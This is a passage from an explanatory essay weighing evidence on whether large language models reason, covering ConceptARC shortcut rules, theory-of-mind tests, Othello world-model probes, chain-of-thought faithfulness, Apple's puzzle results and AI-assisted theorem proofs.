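o3 did slightly better than people on text. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind. An "unintended" one fitted all the examples but relied on something else, and an incorrect one did not fit the examples.

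In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. These are the four rules, slightly shortened:

- A person: remove the top object and the bottom object only.
- Claude: remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions.
- Gemini: sort the shapes by size, and by colour number where sizes are equal, then remove the first two.
- o3: remove every object of the smallest size.

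A made-up grid shows how these rules can give the same answer in one case and different answers in another. The grid has four objects, which from top to bottom contain 3, 6, 7 and 4 squares. The person and Claude would remove the objects with 3 and 4 squares. Gemini would too, because they happen to be the two smallest, while o3 would remove only the one with 3. If the top object had 9 squares instead, the person and Claude would remove the objects with 9 and 4 squares, but Gemini would remove those with 4 and 6.

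In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid, while o3's rule did not fit the examples. Gemini's tie-breaker is especially odd because it depends on blue being 1 and red being 2, and nobody looking at the picture would see any order in the colours.

An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the middle colour from a row. Claude got the right answer with a rule unrelated to position. It found the values that appeared least often, sorted them and took the second smallest.

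In the text runs with Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Numbers contain accidental regularities, and a model that finds one can get full marks. The researchers therefore think that scores on text overstate the models' grasp of the concepts.

When the puzzles were shown as images, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify the rule and still get the grid wrong. Bowman had complained in 2023 that a visual test would hide what a language model could do, and for these models he was at least partly right.

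### How strong the retest is

The weakest part of the comparison is the human figure. The researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers, because some rules were unclear and others were missing. If all of those answers relied on shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human rate would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. If the unclassified answers were like the rest, the rate would be about 9%, still well below o3's. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and nobody collected the rules behind people's wrong answers.

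People also saw pictures, whereas the models used shortcuts when the puzzles were given as numbers. Someone working from rows of digits might well start sorting them too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had used scores on the same numerical puzzles to claim humanlike abstraction, and that the shortcuts undermine that claim however people would have done. The shortcuts do count against the claim, but they don't show that the models are worse than people at forming abstractions from the same material.

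The researchers don't call unintended rules incorrect, and a few examples are always compatible with many rules. A solver who picks an unusual one has still found and applied a rule, which is more than matching a remembered answer. The better objection is that a rule based on colour codes would fail if someone renumbered the colours, while a rule about top and bottom would still work. The team's preliminary experiments on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models do depend on the usual numbering.

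The models may also not have used the rules they stated, but their answers matched those rules in over 90% of the cases the team checked, which makes the rules reasonable evidence. Researchers have a similar dispute about chains of thought. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. The overall proportions hardly changed, so the 27% is more reliable than any single example.

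Finally, all three models date from 2025, and the team did not try their highest reasoning settings. Nobody has yet sorted Astra's rules by hand. Its notes from ARC-AGI-3 track objects, their lengths and the order in which to move them, in a shorthand Astra made up as it played. They read more like the intended kind of rule than Gemini's sorting did, but the foundation picked out a few striking examples, which is much weaker evidence than a count over 480 puzzles.

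### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell described the wider worry in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, three months before Astra's results. People often call AI "jagged" when it does superbly on some problems but fails on others that look similar. We would expect this pattern if her 2023 doubts about exam scores were right.

One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem that researchers at Apple had altered. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. Mitchell also describes a network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly from the rulers in the photographs, since doctors had more often measured the dangerous ones.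 Like a model that sorts colour codes, it scored well for a bad reason. She wants AI researchers to borrow the control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals, which also can't explain their answers.

Chollet's foundation shares many of her doubts but considers "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. In its view, the unevenness follows a pattern in which reasoning models do well where their makers had plenty of material and an automatic way to check answers. If so, one could predict where a model will fail from its training. The kiwi problem counts against this, since school arithmetic is among the best-covered and most easily checked subjects. But the models that failed it are at least a year old, and their successors may solve it.

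## Whether broad ability or internal models amount to reasoning

Bubeck and Bowman, the two researchers in Biever's feature most willing to credit LLMs with reasoning, relied on evidence other than puzzles. Bubeck pointed to the range of things GPT-4 could do, and Bowman pointed to experiments on what happens inside a network as it works.

### Sparks of general intelligence

Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 and published the results in March 2023 as "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They gave it dozens of very different tasks, including proving theorems in the style of Shakespeare and navigating a virtual map from written instructions. In another test, GPT-4 wrote code that drew a unicorn. The team altered the code heavily, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. It succeeded, which required working out which shapes made up the head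 and where a horn belongs. Bubeck told Eisenstein that this was "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

The paper claimed that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI because of the breadth and depth of its abilities. One success might come from a chance resemblance to training material, but dozens of unrelated successes are harder to explain that way. The paper also listed failures, and Bubeck noted that GPT-4 couldn't solve a Sudoku. He didn't think it worked the way people do, and told Biever that it achieved each capability "in its own way".

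Mitchell complained that the team had not probed GPT-4 systematically, and called the work "more like anthropology". She told Eisenstein that nobody could reproduce the experiments, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. Hand-picked examples can support almost any verdict, and a few months later the AI researcher Konstantine Arkoudas tried GPT-4 on 21 challenges and called it "utterly incapable of reasoning". The unicorn is good evidence that GPT-4 could sometimes do surprising things, but little evidence of how reliably it could do them.

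### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Bubeck's team also reported that GPT-4 passed tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want or believe. Ullman told Biever that right answers would not convince him without evidence of an underlying process like the one people use.

He had recently shown why. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had given GPT-3.5 a standard story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label, and GPT-3.5 predicted that she would. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe it:

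| Version of the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Ullman asked where Mark would think the cat was when he came back. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

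Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred sums like 5 × 5 right but completely fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers and not learned to multiply. But he had tested only a handful of stories, on a weaker model than Bubeck's. He also had to correct one of his results, because an accidental double space in the prompt had changed GPT-3.5's answer. (That doesn't do much for GPT-3.5's reputation either.)

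GPT-4 had some of the same trouble. When the container was transparent, it chose the right one of two answers only about 20% of the time. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, added a few words at a time to find out why. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Saying that the character looked at it raised the score to 40%, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. So GPT-4 could mostly work out what she wanted once told what she knew. It missed the common-sense step from looking at something to recognising it, although the words that helped most also came close to giving away the answer.

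Reasoning models do better, but not on everything. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the models had trained on the originals. GPT-5, Claude and two other reasoning models got most of them right. But the models nearly always failed when someone moved an object between transparent containers, or put it on a container instead of in it. In one story, a flower is in plain view on a suitcase when its owner comes home. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that the owner would look where he had left it. Chollet had said he would use this kind of mistake to catch an LLM.

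The best test so far makes the model act on what others know. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) put 28 LLMs into a text game. Each model is a player in a room where people come and go while others move objects between containers. The model is then told which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can tell someone what is there or ask someone, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing any. For example, if its teammate has to answer and already knows the contents, the model should pass.

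When models had to act without writing anything first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models matched people at judging what others knew, but none could reliably tell when it had missed something itself and needed to ask. When models could write out a chain of thought first, the best were nearly perfect on every task.

Ackerman also made the stories harder by adding events or by adding changes in what a character believed. For models that answered without a chain of thought, extra events made little consistent difference, but extra belief changes lowered scores, as we would expect if the models were keeping track of beliefs. This partly provides the evidence of process that Ullman wanted. The human comparison is weaker, since Ackerman tested only ten people and recruited them through AI alignment channels.

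Ullman has since tried to explain why the two sides keep talking past each other. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write that "having" theory of mind could mean giving the same answers as people or reaching those answers by the same computation. They compare a model that only gives the same answers to a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to find out whether animals recognise themselves, without recognising itself.

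The distinction is useful, but the second meaning is very demanding. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about which computation people use. And a model that tracked beliefs differently from people would fail to match their computation, though it would be odd to say that it was only matching patterns.

### The board inside the network

Bowman pointed to an experiment that looked inside a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a network trained only on lists of moves would keep track of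 those colours.

1. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as E3, D3, C5. Nobody told it that there was a board or that the discs had colours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another copy, trained without any of the games that open with C5 (about a quarter of the possible games), did almost as well, so memorised games can't explain the result.
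2. They trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At best, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. When they tried the same thing on an untrained network, it was wrong about 26% of them.
3. They altered the internal activity until the probe read one disc as having changed colour, and let the network continue. Its predictions now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. The old predictions would have had 2.68. The method worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

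The third step is the most important because a probe might pick up information that the network never uses. Here, the network's moves changed when the researchers changed its internal representation of the board.

Bowman took this and other experiments as signs that LLMs had at least a rudimentary ability to reason about abstract concepts. He told Eisenstein that a model given a story will map the physical space where it takes place. He admitted to Biever that the ability was "spotty" and more limited than in people, and that models probably still failed entirely at some kinds of abstract reasoning. But the ability seemed to improve as models grew, and he thought "the basic capacity is there".

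In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell explains why she was not impressed at first. Li and colleagues' successful probe was a small neural network, powerful enough that it might have computed the board from the moves even if the Othello network had only stored a list of them. Linear probes, which are too simple to do this, had been wrong about at least 20% of squares.

Then interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his colleagues found that linear probes did work if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They describe this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), and Mitchell gives the probes' accuracy as 99.5%. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed.

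### A bag of heuristics

By then few people doubted that the network represented the board, but it might still do so in a messy way. In 2024 students in a training programme run by Nanda studied how the network worked out the colours. They found what they called a bag of heuristics, a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. One artificial neuron, for instance, marked B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when someone had just played A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied. Some rules were sometimes wrong, and some contradicted each other, but together they nearly always gave the right board.

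Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made good predictions by piling circles on circles. She worries that such rules would not carry over to a 10 × 10 board, whereas a person who understood Othello could start playing on one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the original finding. They trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it more likely that such networks generally learn the board, but the students had accepted that and were asking whether the network worked out the board by a general rule.

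Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher at Harvard, found a clearer case of the failure Mitchell had in mind. His team trained a model on millions of turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, and it learned to give usable directions between any two points with 99% accuracy. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its directions, the map included routes that passed over Central Park. According to Mims in *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’—and It’s Barely Thinking at All*, the model's performance plummeted when they closed 1% of the roads. A person who knew the streets would have taken a detour.

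One good reply is that a large enough collection of rules can be very capable, and LLMs can hold "untold sackfuls" of them, as Quanta Magazine pointed out in 2025. Another comes from Mitchell, who thinks people, too, probably use a mixture of heuristics and abstract models. She suspects we form abstractions partly because our memories are too small to do without them.

The second is that Vafa's model had learned only directions and the Othello network only Othello, so we can't infer much from either about an LLM trained on most subjects people write about. This also weakens Bowman's argument from Othello. By September 2026 Astra could learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. A collection of very local rules could hardly do that, so at least some of what Astra has learned must be general.

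### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, which might seem to make this probing unnecessary. Bubeck, who now works at OpenAI, more or less accepts those steps as the model's actual reasoning. In July 2026 he discussed an OpenAI model that had solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He said OpenAI had released the chain of thought for anyone to look at.

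That is a stronger claim than he made in 2023, when he said that GPT-4 did not think like a person. He may believe that the systems have changed, since GPT-4 was not a reasoning model. But OpenAI released only a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary can show which mathematical ideas the model tried, but this editing makes it much weaker evidence that the model reasons as people do.

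Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do work, and that writing out the steps improves their answers. But she said that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that a lot of it can be removed without harm. There is experimental support for both points:

- Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task.
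- The same laboratory trained a model only on correct chains. It still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.
- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could do the job of a readable chain of thought.
- A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on models' answers to mathematics questions.

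These results show that a chain of thought can help without being a true account of how the model got its answer. The words can still matter. In the Berkeley and Northeastern study, some 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. In Ackerman's game, models often copied out parts of the story before choosing an action, and the best of them then solved problems that they couldn't solve without writing, so the writing at least served as useful notes. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed also accepted that findings from small open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones, whose companies don't publish the raw chains.

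Kambhampati suspects that the models are doing "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed a vast number of written solutions, and the text it generates before answering makes it more likely to produce something useful that resembles them, much as a person might mumble a few words to jog their memory. That text can help even if it makes little sense. Kambhampati thinks approximate retrieval would also explain why models have improved so much at coding and mathematics, where software can check their answers during training.

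The hypothesis fits well with the experiments on dots and wrong steps. Its weakness is that "approximate" has no clear limit. If retrieval can include combining thousands of partly memorized techniques to solve a problem nobody has solved before, it's hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis. Kambhampati himself calls it a working hypothesis.

### Apple's puzzles and OpenAI's reply

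In 2025 researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which seemed to show where retrieval stops working. They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and kept making them larger. The rule for solving the puzzle stays the same however many discs there are. Yet beyond a certain size the models stopped solving the puzzles, a failure the researchers called "complete accuracy collapse". Kambhampati thinks the models had not learned the rule, and could follow the steps only about as far as their training had taken them.

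Bubeck called the results "wrong". He attributed the failures to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He may well be right about the newer models, since similar findings have quickly become outdated. But he was explaining why the older models failed, which doesn't show that the Apple team measured anything incorrectly. He gave Quanta Magazine no new test and said only that it would be interesting to revisit the results.

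A model might solve a taller tower because it had learned the rule or because its training now covered taller towers. To tell which, researchers would also have to vary the puzzles. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had published similar results, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably and cares less whether anyone calls that reasoning.

### What the theorems settle

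The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest evidence for Bubeck's side. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November, work with AI also led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers.

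These results rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the models had seen the answers, because nobody had them. The proofs also cannot be a lucky imitation of mathematical prose, because every step has to follow from the ones before it. The proof checker Lean has confirmed that the steps follow in the proofs for the Unique Games Conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically, AI systems can produce reasoning of a very high standard.

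Researchers disagree about how the models find the steps. Kambhampati, who called the unit distance result a sign of "wondrous times", can still argue that a model combines pieces of existing proofs. He and Mitchell also point out that ordinary software often guides AI systems and checks their output. Bubeck replies that the unit distance model worked without Lean. The Unique Games proof is even harder for the retrieval hypothesis to explain, because Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said that it introduces a completely new construction. One could still call this recombining known ideas, but that description would also fit much of human mathematics.

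The theorems are less informative about the kind of abstract reasoning that ARC and ConceptARC were meant to test. Proving a theorem means deriving a conclusion from known assumptions, while those puzzles require guessing a rule from a few examples. A system that excels at proofs could still pick odd rules for the puzzles, as o3 did when Mitchell's team retested it.

Mitchell's remaining worry is whether the models can be trusted. She compared reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful although nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than why. That is reasonable in mathematics, where the correctness of a proof doesn't depend on how the model found it. It is riskier in a field like medicine, where a doctor may have to act on a model's diagnosis before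 anyone can check it.
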